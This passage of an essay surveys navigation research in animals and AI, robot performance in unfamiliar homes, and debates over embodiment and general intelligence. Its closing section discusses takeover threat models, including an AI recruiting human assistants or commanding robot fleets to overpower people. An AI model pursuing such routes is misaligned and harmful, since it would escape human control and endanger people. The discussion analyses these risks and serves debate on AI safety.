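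Rylan Schaeffer, Mikail Khona and Ila Fiete disputed this in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022). They trained more than 11,000 networks on path integration. Nearly 90 per cent learned the task, but only about a tenth of those developed anything like a grid. What mattered was how the researchers had told the network to report its position. Grids appeared when the target signal had a peak of activity surrounded by a dip, which Schaeffer's team considered biologically unrealistic, and not when the network simply reported coordinates. (Ben Sorscher and colleagues, who had built some of the earlier models, replied that their theory predicts when grids should appear.)

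The criticism of the explanation seems right, because if most networks can path-integrate without grids, the task alone doesn't explain why grids appear. But the criticism doesn't affect the finding that Banino's agent took new shortcuts, which doesn't depend on whether the agent resembles a rat's brain.

Erik Wijmans and colleagues made a stronger case for learned maps in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (2023). Their agents moved through simulated houses, sensing only their own movement. Each agent received its goal as coordinates relative to its starting point, and nothing in its design favoured mapping. In houses they had never visited, the agents reached the goal about 95 per cent of the time, often by following walls after bumping into them.

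The researchers then gave a second agent the memory the first had built up on its journey. The second agent made the same trip by a shorter route, without the first one's detours. The researchers could also reconstruct a rough floor plan from the memory, though the plan left out excursions that had led nowhere. A desert ant's running sum records only where the ant is relative to its nest, whereas these agents had also stored where the obstacles were, well enough for another agent to use the information.

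The agents learned this by moving and colliding, so they had a simulated body of sorts. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Keyon Vafa and colleagues used only turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in New York to train a model of the kind that underlies language models. Its next turn was almost always legal, and it usually found a valid route between two points.

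Vafa's team used an idea from formal language theory to test whether the model had learned the street map. Two taxis that reach the same junction by different routes, with the same destination, have the same options from there on. A model that has learned the map should therefore accept the same continuations for both, and different ones for taxis at different junctions. The model often failed this test. The map the researchers reconstructed from its answers contained streets that don't exist, some crossing over others at impossible angles.

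When the team closed 1 per cent of the streets, the false map caused the share of journeys with valid directions to fall from nearly 100 per cent to 67 per cent. A young starling moved to Switzerland has a similar problem, because its method works on the usual route but fails off it. Models trained on random wanderings instead of efficient journeys learned a better map, probably because they had seen more of the city. The failure shows that learning to predict good routes doesn't guarantee an accurate map, though text might still teach one.

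### Space in language models

Language models learn some geography. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2024), Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark gave Meta's Llama 2 models the names of places and recorded the activity inside the network. They then fitted a linear probe, a weighted sum of the activity of many units, to predict each place's latitude and longitude. For places around the world, the largest model's probe accounted for about nine tenths of the variation in position (an R² of about 0.9).

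Text contains information about where places are. In 2009, Max Louwerse and Rolf Zwaan showed that they could estimate the positions of American cities from how often newspapers mention them in similar contexts. A language model may therefore store Lisbon's location without being able to navigate a room.

For that, a model has to keep track of a layout it has only just met. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) describes probes for such layouts, with R² values of at most 0.37 to 0.40. The researchers also replaced part of the activity in the models' middle layers with activity from a different spatial situation. The answers shifted towards that situation, so the stored information does influence behaviour. But the information faded quickly, and different spatial tasks relied on largely separate features, whereas an animal with a cognitive map could use one map for all of them.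 At least some of these results come from Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, and may not hold for the largest models.

Language models have particular trouble with point of view. *SpatialText* (2026) tests them with written descriptions only, so problems with processing images can't explain their errors. Models could retrieve stated facts about a layout and reason about it in a fixed frame such as north and south, which is something like using the chart. They failed badly when they had to work out how things look from a particular position, and sometimes fell back on associations that are common in text, an error the researchers call the "bed-north hallucination". A Carolinian navigator has roughly the opposite strengths, since etak works from the canoe's point of view.

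Adding video doesn't solve the problem. *Mind over Space* (2026) gave models footage filmed by someone moving through a building, asked them to plan a route, and checked the route in a simulator. Ordinary training didn't produce this ability, and plans got worse as routes got longer. The main difficulty was spatial reasoning rather than recognising what was in the footage. Further training in building an explicit map and planning around landmarks helped.

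*Lost in Aggregation* (2026) uses mazes to try to locate the failure more precisely. Models that had to give a complete route at once almost never succeeded once mazes reached 10 × 10 cells. But in much larger mazes, the same models correctly answered 30 to 75 per cent of separate questions about whether a cell was passable, how a junction was laid out, or which way the goal lay.

Errors compounding over many moves explain part of the collapse. The shortest possible route between opposite corners of a 10 × 10 maze takes 18 moves. A model that was right 75 per cent of the time at each move would get all 18 right in about 0.6 per cent of attempts (0.75¹⁸). To succeed nine times in ten, it would have to be right about 99.4 per cent of the time at each move. In another condition, an ordinary program carried out each step and called the language model only at junctions. GPT-4o's success rate then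 rose by as much as 92 percentage points in medium-sized mazes, but it collapsed again by the time mazes reached 30 × 30.

These results are hard to reconcile with Astra's, because some of the ARC-AGI-3 games involve finding a way through a space. GPT-4o's age explains part of the difference, since it dates from 2024. The conditions also differ, because an agent in a game sees the result of each move and can correct mistakes, while a model that writes out a whole route in advance cannot. In a more elaborate set-up that allowed it to run code, Astra dealt with a maze full of guards by writing a program called maze_solver.py and another to check its predictions against what happened.

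Whether that counts as spatial ability depends partly on whether we credit the model alone or the model together with its tools, as with the navigator and the satellite receiver. Either way, Astra handled space by turning it into coordinates and rules, which is abstract problem-solving applied to navigation. This works very well for a game on a grid.

### Moravec's paradox

A game on a grid leaves out most of what makes physical work hard. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was fairly easy to get computers to play draughts or take intelligence tests like an adult, but very hard to give them a one-year-old's ability to see and move. People now call this Moravec's paradox. Ma and Narayanan accept that the paradox still applies to AI, and add socialising and recognising emotions to the things that are easy for people and hard for machines.

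Moravec's explanation, like Brooks's, was that perception and movement have been evolving for far longer than abstract reasoning. We find seeing easy because the brain does an enormous amount of work without our noticing, and algebra hard because we have no comparable machinery for it.

The age of a skill can't fully explain how hard it is for machines, though. Path integration is ancient, and a wheeled robot of the 1990s could do it with cheap light sensors and addition. Fast flight is old as well. *Champion-level Drone Racing Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Elia Kaufmann and colleagues, 2023) describes a drone that won 15 of 25 races against three human champions. It trained largely in simulation, which was possible because the researchers could model the drone and the course accurately. In April 2025, a drone from Delft University of Technology beat human champions at a race in Abu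 Dhabi using a single forward-facing camera.

Robots still struggle to handle varied objects in places that nobody has modelled. A drone should never touch anything, whereas a robot that folds a shirt has to deal with friction, hidden creases and cloth that changes shape whenever the robot pulls it. Robots also have far less data to learn from than language models do. The roboticist Ken Goldberg estimated in 2025 that a person would need about 100,000 years to read the text that trains a large language model, and no comparable record exists of what a hand does and feels. If the shortage of data is the main problem, the paradox should weaken as robots collect more experience.

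### Robots in unfamiliar rooms

Many robots of 2025 and 2026 run on vision-language-action models. Each starts as a network trained on images and text from the internet. Researchers then train it on recordings of robots, usually with a person operating the arm, to turn a camera image and an instruction such as "put the cup in the sink" into a movement. OpenVLA, an openly available model that Moo Jin Kim and colleagues released in 2024, learned from 970,000 such recordings. It represents each movement as seven numbers, which cover the hand's change in position and rotation and the gripper, and predicts them much as a language model predicts words. The π0 model, from the company Physical Intelligence, produces smoother sequences of up to 50 movements per second.

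Data recorded on one robot can help train another with a different body. In 2023, the Open X-Embodiment project combined recordings from 22 kinds of robot, and individual robots often performed better after training on the combined data. This is some evidence against the view that a physical skill belongs entirely to a particular body. However, the arms in the collection were fairly similar, and there is little reason to expect the data to help a warbler-sized robot fly.

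Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025) is the most relevant test of how robots perform in unfamiliar places. The company recorded about 400 hours of mobile robots doing chores in roughly 100 homes, but 97.6 per cent of the examples in the first stage of training came from other sources, such as other robots and the web. When the trained robot was told to put dishes in a sink or tidy a bedroom in a new home, it could often do much of the job. In a related test, the model with the most varied training did about as well in a new home as one that had trained in that home.

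The failures were mostly physical. Some drawers had unfamiliar handles, some cabinets were hard to open, and the robot's arm sometimes hid the spill it was supposed to wipe. The robot also sometimes strayed from its task, opening and closing the same drawer several times. Physical Intelligence ran these tests itself. It also ran the tests of a later model, π*0.6, which learned from its own practice as well as from people. In November 2025 the company reported that this practice had roughly halved the failure rate on some of its hardest tasks.

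Workplaces are easier for robots when the job stays the same. The company Figure says its humanoid robots loaded more than 90,000 metal parts at a BMW factory in South Carolina over 11 months. The work is useful, but it is more like a young migratory bird's fixed routine than competence in a new place.

Models do less well in tests run by people who didn't build them. In *Evaluating π0 in the Wild* (2025), researchers at the University of Pennsylvania tested an unmodified π0 on a robot in their own laboratory. RoboChallenge, which the robotics company Dexmal runs with the AI platform Hugging Face, lets developers submit models to control real robot arms in 30 tabletop tasks. The BEHAVIOR challenge, organised mainly from Stanford, tests models on 50 long household chores in simulation. In *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), Senyu Fei and colleagues retested models that had done well on a popular simulated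 test, after changing details such as the camera angle and the arm's starting position.

| Test | Conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania, π0 (2025) | Real arm, unfamiliar laboratory, no further training | Success on roughly 20–50% of attempts at simple tasks |
| RoboChallenge, π0.5 (2025) | Real arms, further training on each task | 43% success |
| RoboChallenge, Spirit v1.5 (January 2026) | Same | 50% success |
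| BEHAVIOR, winning entry (2025) | Simulated chores, with demonstrations of each | 26%, including credit for partly finished chores |
| LIBERO-Plus (2025) | Simulated arm, modest changes to the scene | From 95% to below 30% |

The rows aren't comparable, because a long chore offers many more chances to fail than moving one object. But together they show that robots perform much worse when somebody else sets the conditions than they do at their best. Fei's team also found that models tended to ignore the instruction, which suggests that some of them had learned what usually happens in a given scene rather than what the words meant.

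Narrow skills can transfer much better to new settings. In *Robot Utility Models* (2024), Haritheja Etukuru and colleagues trained separate models for five simple tasks, such as opening a drawer or picking up a bag. In new rooms with new objects, the models succeeded about 90 per cent of the time on average when the robot could check the result and try again.

Moravec's paradox still holds for the robots of 2025 and early 2026, though less starkly than in 1988. The best of them can do something sensible in a kitchen they have never seen, which the machines Moravec wrote about couldn't. Progress on puzzles has been much faster. The leading score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 1 per cent to nearly 100 per cent in about six months. Robotics is also moving quickly, so figures from 2025 may already understate what the newest robots can do.

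### The argument over whether general intelligence needs a body

None of this shows whether general intelligence requires a body. A clumsy system might still be generally intelligent, or its clumsiness might come from a gap in its understanding of the world.

In *NeuroAI and Beyond*, a report from a workshop of neuroscientists and AI researchers, Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues (2026) hypothesise that a body is necessary for intelligence, though perhaps not sufficient. Their main premise is that humans and other animals are the only universally accepted examples of intelligent agents, and all of them have bodies. They add that if intelligence means adaptive behaviour in a changing environment, octopuses and dolphins clearly have it, and such behaviour is on an evolutionary continuum with our own. On this view, language models may show "simulated" general intelligence, while actual general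 intelligence could depend on having a body.

An argument from known examples is weak when the examples have so much in common. Every agreed case of intelligence has a body, but each also consists of living cells and comes from a long line of ancestors, and few people conclude that general intelligence requires cells or ancestors. To single out the body, we need a reason to think that intelligence depends on it. The reason Fellous and colleagues give is that an agent learns how the world behaves by acting on it and getting a response. But a program could also act and get responses without a physical body.

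Their own definition allows for this, at least in part. They count a physical, biological or simulated system as embodied if it is autonomous, senses and acts on its surroundings, and keeps an identity over time. Wijmans's blind agents, which learned their way around simulated houses, nearly meet this definition. Ma and Narayanan define embodiment as presence in the physical world, so a robot that exists only in a physics simulator would be embodied under the first definition but not the second. This difference accounts for some of the disagreement. The remaining question is whether an agent could be generally intelligent without even a simulated body, if it dealt only with websites, files and people's messages.

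Ma and Narayanan think that it could, as long as its symbols are grounded. They describe a language model that browses the web, stores files, writes its own tools and tries to make a certain amount of money. It might sell code, see which products earned most and adjust its plans. The bank balance and the customers' replies would connect its symbols to something outside them.

Ma and Narayanan's conclusion rests on their four-part definition of intelligence (motivation, prediction, causal understanding and learning from experience). They defend it by arguing that an agent with all four properties would satisfy each of five established definitions. This is a better defence than stipulating a definition, but it is a little hasty. One of the five, from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, concerns achieving goals in "a wide range of environments". An agent that learns from experience only online might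 have all four properties there and still be helpless in a kitchen. Ma and Narayanan reply that intelligence is mastery of one's own environment, which for this agent doesn't include kitchens. By that standard, however, a warbler's inability to use spreadsheets wouldn't count against its intelligence either.

The example also relies on more physical help than it first appears to. All the ideas have to come from the agent, but a cooperative human gets it past checks for bots, verifies its identity and transfers the money. This doesn't refute the argument, since executives also rely on other people to carry out their plans, but it does mean that the agent can manage without a body partly because a human acts for it.

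Some critics say that a computer already has a body, because it is a physical object. Ma and Narayanan answer that the same computation gives the same result on any suitable machine. That is true, but some machines take longer to produce the result. A robot that computes the right movement for catching a falling cup still fails if it finishes after the cup has landed. Fellous and colleagues include the timing of sensors and muscles in what they mean by embodiment, so the hardware matters for skills like this, though much less for a proof or a contract.

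Researchers disagree about whether text alone can provide grounding. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad compared a system that defines symbols only with other symbols to someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Ma and Narayanan also cite the opposite view, partly because of results like Gurnee and Tegmark's, in which a model's internal states correspond to real places. Their argument doesn't depend on the answer, since an agent that acts online gets feedback from outside its text.

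In *What General Intelligence Requires*, Bakshi (2026) takes a position between the two. He thinks the strong claim, that no system without a body could achieve general intelligence, "goes beyond the available evidence". He defends the moderate claim that bodily experience provides some cognitive structures that training on language can't. Bakshi works at a law firm in New Delhi and draws on law and economics as well as AI research, but his case on this point comes mostly from psychology and neurology.

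His main premise is that human concepts grow out of sensing and moving, as Lakoff and Johnson argue. He also cites the neurologist Antonio Damasio's patients, who could still reason logically but made bad choices because they had lost access to bodily signals that normally inform decisions. He thinks robot models don't overcome this objection, because they learn their concepts from internet text and pictures before they get a body, while a child starts with a body and learns from text and pictures later.

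The premise supports a claim about how humans acquire concepts, but it doesn't show that nothing else could produce them, so "can't" is a strong word for a moderate position. Children with severe spinal muscular atrophy may never crawl or walk, yet they usually develop normal intelligence. This makes it unlikely that a great deal of movement is essential. It isn't evidence that a mind could do without a body altogether, because these children still see, hear and feel.

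Bakshi lists embodiment among 23 constraints on general intelligence, and his first criterion for including a constraint is that any general intelligence would need it. If the evidence doesn't show that general intelligence requires a body, embodiment hasn't met that criterion. He would do better to treat it as a candidate constraint, as he does with most of the others.

The recent results on abstract games make the strong claim harder to defend than it was even a year ago, because they show systems without physical bodies exploring something new and working out its rules. Defenders can reply that these systems learned from text and so inherited what its writers had learned through their bodies, and they may well be right. But if a machine can acquire intelligence from text, it doesn't need a body of its own, even though the people who wrote the text did.

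The moderate claim is easier to test. Researchers could train two models on the same text, give one long practice at controlling a robot and the other equal practice with software, and then compare them on problems that require neither. If bodily experience supplies concepts that text can't, the robot-trained model should do better on at least some of those problems, such as reasoning about forces or working out what someone else can see. If it improved only at handling objects, controlling the robot would have taught it a skill without making it more generally intelligent.

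## Animal navigation in arguments about general AI

People who write about the future of AI often cite animals with small brains and remarkable skills. Some use them to argue that intelligence has no single scale, or that matching living things would be harder than it looks. Others use them to argue that humans have more general intelligence than any other species. These arguments are often only a few sentences long, so it helps to write out what they assume.

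### Chomsky's ants

In the interview *Noam Chomsky Speaks on What ChatGPT Is Really Good For* (Chomsky and Polychroniou, 2023), the linguist Noam Chomsky was asked whether machines were likely to become smarter than humans. He replied that machines overtook humans in performance long ago, as a calculator does at arithmetic. But he said the desert ants in his backyard exceed human navigational capacities "in principle, not just performance". He added that there is no Great Chain of Being with humans at the top.

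The contrast comes from linguistics. A speaker's competence is the knowledge of the language stored in her brain, and her performance is what she does with it on a particular occasion. If she loses track of a very long sentence, she has run out of short-term memory, but she hasn't stopped knowing English. Chomsky's argument seems to be this:

1. Desert ants have a greater competence for navigation than humans have.
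2. If there were a ladder of intelligence with humans at the top, no animal would have a greater competence than humans for any cognitive task.
3. Therefore, there is no such ladder.

The conclusion follows, so someone who believes in the ladder has to reject one of the premises.

The claim about ants is open to question. An ant finds its way home by adding up distances and directions, which a person can also do with a tape measure, a protractor and some trigonometry. Chomsky attributes the calculator's advantage mainly to our limited time and memory. By the same reasoning, a person with unlimited time and memory could do the ant's calculation. People can even do it approximately without tools. In *Nonvisual Navigation by Blind and Sighted* (1993), Jack Loomis and colleagues led blind and blindfolded people along two sides of a triangle and asked them to walk straight back to the start, which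 they did with systematic errors. The ant's advantage may therefore be greater accuracy and a sense for polarised light, neither of which is obviously a difference in principle.

Chomsky could reply that competence means a particular inborn system, and that working out a route on paper uses a different one. Similarly, an adult might decode an artificial language as a puzzle without acquiring it the way infants acquire English. On this reading the ant does have something we lack, but the premise then amounts to the unsurprising claim that other species inherit specialised systems we don't.

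The claim about the ladder is also doubtful, because an overall ranking could put humans first even if ants navigate better, just as a decathlon champion can lose some events. The ants' skill disproves only a strict ladder on which the top species is best at everything. But there is no agreed way to combine cognitive abilities into one score, as there is for decathlon events, so anyone who prefers an overall ranking has to say how much navigation should count and why.

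Chomsky also uses navigation to make a point about explanation. He imagines an AI enthusiast, Tom Jones, who tells biologists to stop studying migration because airline pilots get the same results or better. Jones gives similar advice to people who study Polynesian navigators, since naval vessels cross the ocean all the time. We would laugh at him, and Chomsky thinks we should also laugh at the idea that chatbots explain how people learn language.

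Chomsky is plainly right about migration. An airliner's arrival in Nairobi is no evidence of how a warbler gets to Africa. His comparison with chatbots also depends on the claim that language models learn "impossible" languages, which no infant could acquire, just as well as real ones. Julie Kallini and colleagues tested this in *Mission: Impossible Language Models* (2024) by training small models on altered English, for example with the words shuffled or with grammatical markers positioned by counting words. The models learned these versions less well than ordinary English, though the difference was small for some of them. This result counts against Chomsky's reason for saying that we could never learn anything about language from a chatbot, though it doesn't make a chatbot a theory of language.

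Chomsky accepts that future engineering may surpass the human capacity to act, and he treats the point about competence as separate.

### The squirrel and the centre fielder

In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, a 2017 essay on his blog The Technium, *Wired*'s founding executive editor Kevin Kelly argues that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept.

Kelly's argument has three premises. First, intelligence consists of many kinds of cognition, such as deduction, spatial reasoning and long-term memory. Second, different minds are best at different kinds. For example, a squirrel can remember the exact locations of several thousand acorns for years, which no human could, but it is dim in other ways. Third, nobody has a single measure that combines these kinds or could correctly rank a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla. Kelly concludes from these premises that "smarter" has no meaning.

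The squirrel's memory is probably not that good. In *Grey Squirrels Remember the Locations of Buried Nuts* (1991), Lucia Jacobs and Emily Liman tested squirrels on ten nuts each, after up to 12 days. Clark's nutcracker would have been a better example, though Kelly's argument works equally well with either animal.

*Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a reply from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, leaves open whether intelligence has many dimensions but denies that this would make "smarter" meaningless. Its example is playing centre field in baseball, which takes running, throwing, hitting and several other skills. Every major-league centre fielder is far better at the job than the reply's author because each is better at every one of those skills. Likewise, one mind could be more intelligent than another by being better in every dimension.

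This gives "smarter" a clear meaning without weighing one skill against another. If each mind has a list of scores, mind A is smarter than mind B when A scores at least as high on every item and higher on at least one. Some pairs, such as a human and a squirrel, can't be ranked this way, so Kelly is right about that pair. But his argument requires the comparison to be meaningless for every possible machine, and it is meaningful for some.

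The Princeton standard is far too strict, though, as a test of when to worry. If two minds were evenly matched on 20 unrelated skills, the chance of a particular one leading on all 20 would be about one in a million (0.5²⁰). A machine that beat us at everything except remembering where it had buried acorns wouldn't qualify as smarter, but it would still be a reason to worry. The author expects machines to pass us in one dimension after another over a long period, rather than all at once. The last few years seem to fit this pattern, with rapid progress on abstract games and much slower progress on opening unfamiliar drawers.

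A reader of the Princeton post raised the good objection that we know roughly which skills make a centre fielder, and can measure them, but have no such list for intelligence. If machine intelligence works quite differently from ours, we may even be using one word for two things. This makes it hard to say when a machine is more intelligent overall, but it is much less of a problem for particular tasks, where we can check which does better.

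In *The Problem with Intelligence*, Mike Loukides (2022) complains that we judge birds' intelligence by what humans are good at, but never judge humans' by how well they store food compared with a boreal chickadee, which may hide 80,000 seeds. He would drop the idea of general intelligence and define intelligence separately for each application. Separate definitions would suit an engineer building a search engine, who knows what it is for, but would be less useful to someone who wants to know how many other jobs the same system could do.

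### Whether biological trade-offs bind machines

Kelly also argues that even if "smarter" made sense, nothing made or born could be the best at everything. A mind that does everything is like a Swiss army knife, and specialists will outperform it at each task. He thinks our own minds aren't general either, but a very specific type that evolved to help us survive on this planet. He also asks how we know that humans aren't already near the limit of intelligence.

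The neuroscientist Erik Hoel developed this into a "no free lunch" argument, that getting better at one cognitive skill makes a mind worse at others. The phrase comes from mathematical theorems showing that every search method does equally well when averaged over all possible problems, because whatever it gains on some problems it loses on the rest. But most of those problems have no pattern to exploit. The real world has many patterns, so the theorems don't rule out one mind being better than another at nearly everything people care about.

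The blogger Kaura replied to both writers in *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*. Kaura accepts that trade-offs exist but argues that many of ours come from being animals. Brains use a lot of energy and have to get rid of heat. A baby's head must fit through the pelvis of a mother who walks upright. Neurons in the cortex can't get much smaller before random openings of their ion channels make them misfire. Evolution also shaped human minds for getting along in groups and having children, not for understanding physics. A machine could do without much of this and use the freed resources for something else.

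If birds that migrate further have smaller brains because brain tissue is heavy to carry over long distances, that trade-off does not apply to an AI system running in a stationary data centre.

The reply is weaker where it relies on the fact that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Kaura suggests that if skills competed, we should see the opposite. But people differ in health, schooling and much else that affects all their scores at once, so the correlation could hide a trade-off between skills. It is also weak evidence about the choices a machine's designer faces.

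Machines also have trade-offs, many of which involve time. Kelly uses this point to dispute the claim that a computer could run any mind. He argues that the theory of computation ignores time, which animals can't do, and concludes that very human-like thought would need very human-like tissue. Kaura replies that a dangerous or useful machine wouldn't have to think like a human, only to be good at predicting and influencing the world. The same reply applies to the squirrel example, since finding acorns matters very little for influencing the world.

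A generalist can sometimes make its own specialists, as GPT-6 Astra did when it wrote its maze solver. It doesn't need to be as good as the specialist at the task, but it has to recognise when one would help, which is a fairly general skill. So Kelly's trade-offs give us a reason to expect machines with uneven abilities, but not to think that those abilities have to stop near the human level.

### Emulating a whole bird

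To emulate a brain is to simulate it in enough detail to reproduce what it does. Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher at AI Impacts, a group that studies how AI might develop, applied the idea to birds. Heninger (2023), in *Whole Bird Emulation requires Quantum Mechanics*, labels his essay "written for engagement" and promises a more sober analysis later, so it would be unfair to treat it as his settled view. But the argument is worth taking apart:

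1. If we knew how hard it is to emulate a whole bird, we would have an upper limit on how hard it is to build an AI that can do everything a bird can.
2. To emulate a bird's navigation, we would have to calculate the quantum state of a pair of electron spins.
3. That is a much finer level of detail than cells or proteins.
4. Therefore, emulating a bird is harder than most people would expect, and we should raise our estimates accordingly.

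The calculation concerns the radical-pair mechanism, so the second premise assumes that living birds really use it. Suppose that they do.

Heninger lists several caveats. A simulator could treat most of the bird much more coarsely, and the quantum system is simple. The rest of the bird responds only to how much of each chemical product the reaction makes, so ordinary methods should be enough once those amounts are calculated.

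Two electron spins have four joint states, and each hydrogen nucleus that interacts with them doubles the number, giving 4,096 states with 10 nuclei and about 4.2 million with 20. The computation therefore grows quickly as the model gets more realistic. But a programmer could do it in advance and store the results in a table, with one entry for each angle between the bird's head and the magnetic field. The simulated bird would look up the answer as it flew.

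Heninger's main response is that we should expect to find the simplest quantum effects first. If one part of a bird needs quantum mechanics, other parts may need it in more complicated ways that nobody has detected. A later comment on AI Impacts' blog describes the effect in the compass as simpler than even a two-particle problem, and suggests that we know of such a simple effect mostly because simple effects are easier to discover. It's reasonable to suspect that more complicated effects exist, but the bird's compass is weak evidence for them.

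Other readers thought the essay had picked the wrong quantum effect. One pointed out on LessWrong, a forum where people often discuss AI, that every chemical bond in a bird depends on quantum mechanics. Simulating all those bonds from first principles would take far more work than simulating one pair of spins. A similar exchange took place there years earlier, under *Might whole brain emulation require quantum-level emulation?* (lukeprog, 2011). In the top reply, a commenter said that ion pumps already depend on quantum mechanics and asked whether we could model them more simply. If we can replace an ion pump with a measured rate, we can probably do the same for a cryptochrome.

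The most direct reply was that one could add a compass to the model. The rejoinder on LessWrong was that an added compass wouldn't behave like the bird's. A weak magnetic field oscillating at the right frequency disorients a robin but wouldn't have the same effect on a model with an ordinary compass. Somebody could add a detector that switched the compass off in such fields, but patches like this work only for effects we already know about. A model with the right physics would be more likely to behave like the bird in circumstances nobody had thought to test.

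Each side is right for a different purpose. A biologist predicting how robins will behave near a new radio transmitter has to copy the mechanism, including its failures. An engineer building a machine to cross the North Sea only has to match the function, and would regard the robin's sensitivity to radio noise as a fault.

Robots modelled on animals divide in the same way. The Sahabot reproduced much of an ant's function on wheels, while Barbara Webb built her robot cricket to test a mechanism. The blog Jabberwocking uses the example of aeroplanes, which don't flap their wings, to argue that a machine could think well without thinking as we do. Kelly uses the same example to argue that machine intelligence will be alien rather than superhuman. The example supports their shared claim that different means can serve the same end, but it can't be used to predict how well the machine will perform.

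The line between mechanism and function depends on how much of a bird's behaviour an AI has to match. If it has to match what the bird would do in every possible situation, copying the bird in great detail may be the only way. But when we say an AI "can do everything a bird can", we normally mean that it can match the bird's achievements, such as flying, singing and finding its way to Africa.

That matters for Heninger's opening premise. Emulating a bird is one way to build an AI with a bird's abilities, so building such an AI is at most as hard as emulating the bird. If emulation turns out to be harder than we thought, the difficulty of building the AI can stay the same. The discovery should raise our estimate of that difficulty only if we had expected emulation to be the easiest way to build the AI, and emulation clearly isn't the easiest way to reproduce the compass.

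### Falcons, whales and machines

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, draw the opposite lesson from animals. In *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, on the book's website, they point out that a peregrine falcon can dive at 240 miles per hour (about 390 km/h) and a sperm whale can dive miles deep, but neither could survive the other's dive. Humans have gone faster than the falcon and deeper than the whale in machines they designed.

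Yudkowsky and Soares's argument also depends on a premise about evolution. Our ancestors didn't live in the deep sea or the sky, so natural selection gave them no instincts for either. Special instincts therefore can't explain what humans achieved there, and the explanation must be a more versatile ability, which they call general intelligence. They say it comes in degrees. Deep Blue could play only chess, while a successor of the program that mastered Go could also learn chess and Atari games.

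Chomsky compared what ants and humans can do with the equipment they were born with, so this argument doesn't address his point. A submarine doesn't make anyone a better diver in that sense. Yudkowsky and Soares don't deny this. They say that human intelligence isn't universal and that people can't match the best chess programs unaided. So someone can accept everything they say about falcons and whales and still hold that the ant or the warbler is the better navigator.

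The range of human achievements is relevant to Kelly's view that our minds are one narrow type among many, with no special claim to be general. If that were the whole story, it would be surprising that one species has reached the ocean floor and the Moon, and has taken tiny tracking devices to warblers' nests. Kelly could reply that these achievements all come from a single talent for making tools and sharing knowledge. But most people would call a talent general if it applies to flying, diving, medicine and navigation.

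It is harder to say whether this ability belongs to individuals or to societies. No individual could build a submarine from scratch, and humans had brains like ours for tens of thousands of years before anyone built one. Much of the ability belongs to a society that stores what its members learn. Kaura similarly argues that we are not very impressive individually, but that as a civilisation we live almost anywhere and use resources that no other animal can. Individual minds must still contribute something, since dogs have lived alongside people throughout the history of engineering without learning to engineer.

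The choice of measures also favours humans. Yudkowsky and Soares compare speed and depth, with no limit on the machine's weight. In 2003, a model aircraft built by Maynard Hill's team, weighing about five kilograms, flew itself about 3,000 km across the Atlantic. A willow warbler weighs less than ten grams and flies more than four times as far, refuelling on insects along the way. Nobody has built a ten-gram machine that can do that. People have used engineering to outdo animals on the measures they have worked on, but that doesn't mean they have matched everything the animals can do.

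Yudkowsky and Soares explain generality with a navigation example. After moving to a new town, Alice memorises the routes she needs, while Beth studies a map. Alice may be quicker on her usual routes, but Beth can get anywhere. This resembles the difference between a young starling and an adult. Yet flexible navigation alone doesn't make an animal general, as the reed warbler shows. Beth's map is better evidence of generality when, in their other examples, she uses it to avoid rush-hour traffic or to design the streets of another town. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that there is no mature theory of generality and that they can't define it formally. For now, they suggest looking at how much something can learn, not how much it knows.

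### From missing skills to limited power

Kelly's essay begins with the question he hears most often, whether AIs will take all our jobs and resources and drive humans extinct. A reader of the ant, squirrel and robin examples might answer no, because AI lacks too many of the abilities that animals and human bodies have. That argument works only if replacing or overpowering people requires those abilities.

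Most animal skills clearly aren't needed to transform the world. A reader of Heninger's essay remarked that the arrival of humans was transformative even though humans don't have all the powers of birds. Passenger pigeons once flew over North America in flocks of millions. Although the pigeons were better navigators than humans, hunters with guns and nets, who learned by telegraph where the birds were nesting, helped to wipe them out, and the last one died in a zoo in 1914.

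The hunters did have hands, however, and most AI systems don't. How much this matters depends on the job. A system could replace an accountant or a programmer without hands, but to replace a plumber it would need a robot that can handle unfamiliar kitchens, which robots in 2025 and early 2026 managed only some of the time.

Causing a disaster may take even less skill. Chomsky, who doubts that chatbots understand language at all, thinks that removing humans from threat evaluation in automated missile defence would end civilisation. The machine in his example needs neither a body nor general intelligence, because people have already connected it to the missiles.

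Deliberately overpowering people would be much harder, and here an AI's lack of a body is a real obstacle. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are setting up an organisation to study the safety of robots, say that digital AI acts on the physical world only through people. Yudkowsky and Soares don't find this reassuring. In *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, they suggest that companies may put AIs in charge of fleets of robots, or that a superintelligent AI might need only a couple of human assistants with access to a laboratory. People already follow instructions from employers they have never met, so an AI could plausibly recruit assistants, but it is unclear whether a few would be enough.

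Kelly rejects what he calls "thinkism", the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. He says no amount of thinking about existing papers will reveal how cells age, because somebody has to run the experiments, and experiments on living things take time. This limit applies to a hostile AI as much as to a helpful one. Kaura concedes that materials and slow physical processes could be the main limit on a young superintelligence. But people want AI to help with hard real-world problems, so they will probably give it the data and equipment it lacks. Kelly's argument is therefore a good reason to expect delays, but not permanent safety.

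Heninger reached a similar position in a later essay, AI Impacts' *My Current Thoughts on the AI Strategic Landscape*. He thinks emulating a brain on an ordinary computer is probably impossible, and notes that nobody has managed it even for a worm with 302 neurons. He also doubts that AI will ever do everything humans can do. But he thinks killing all humans, though very hard, is easier than replicating everything they do, so his doubts about general AI don't rule out catastrophe. His gut feeling put the chance of catastrophe at perhaps 3 per cent, and he still supported slowing AI development. Lawfare's review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book treats it as an open question whether a misaligned AI, one whose goals conflict with ours, would succeed in overthrowing humanity.

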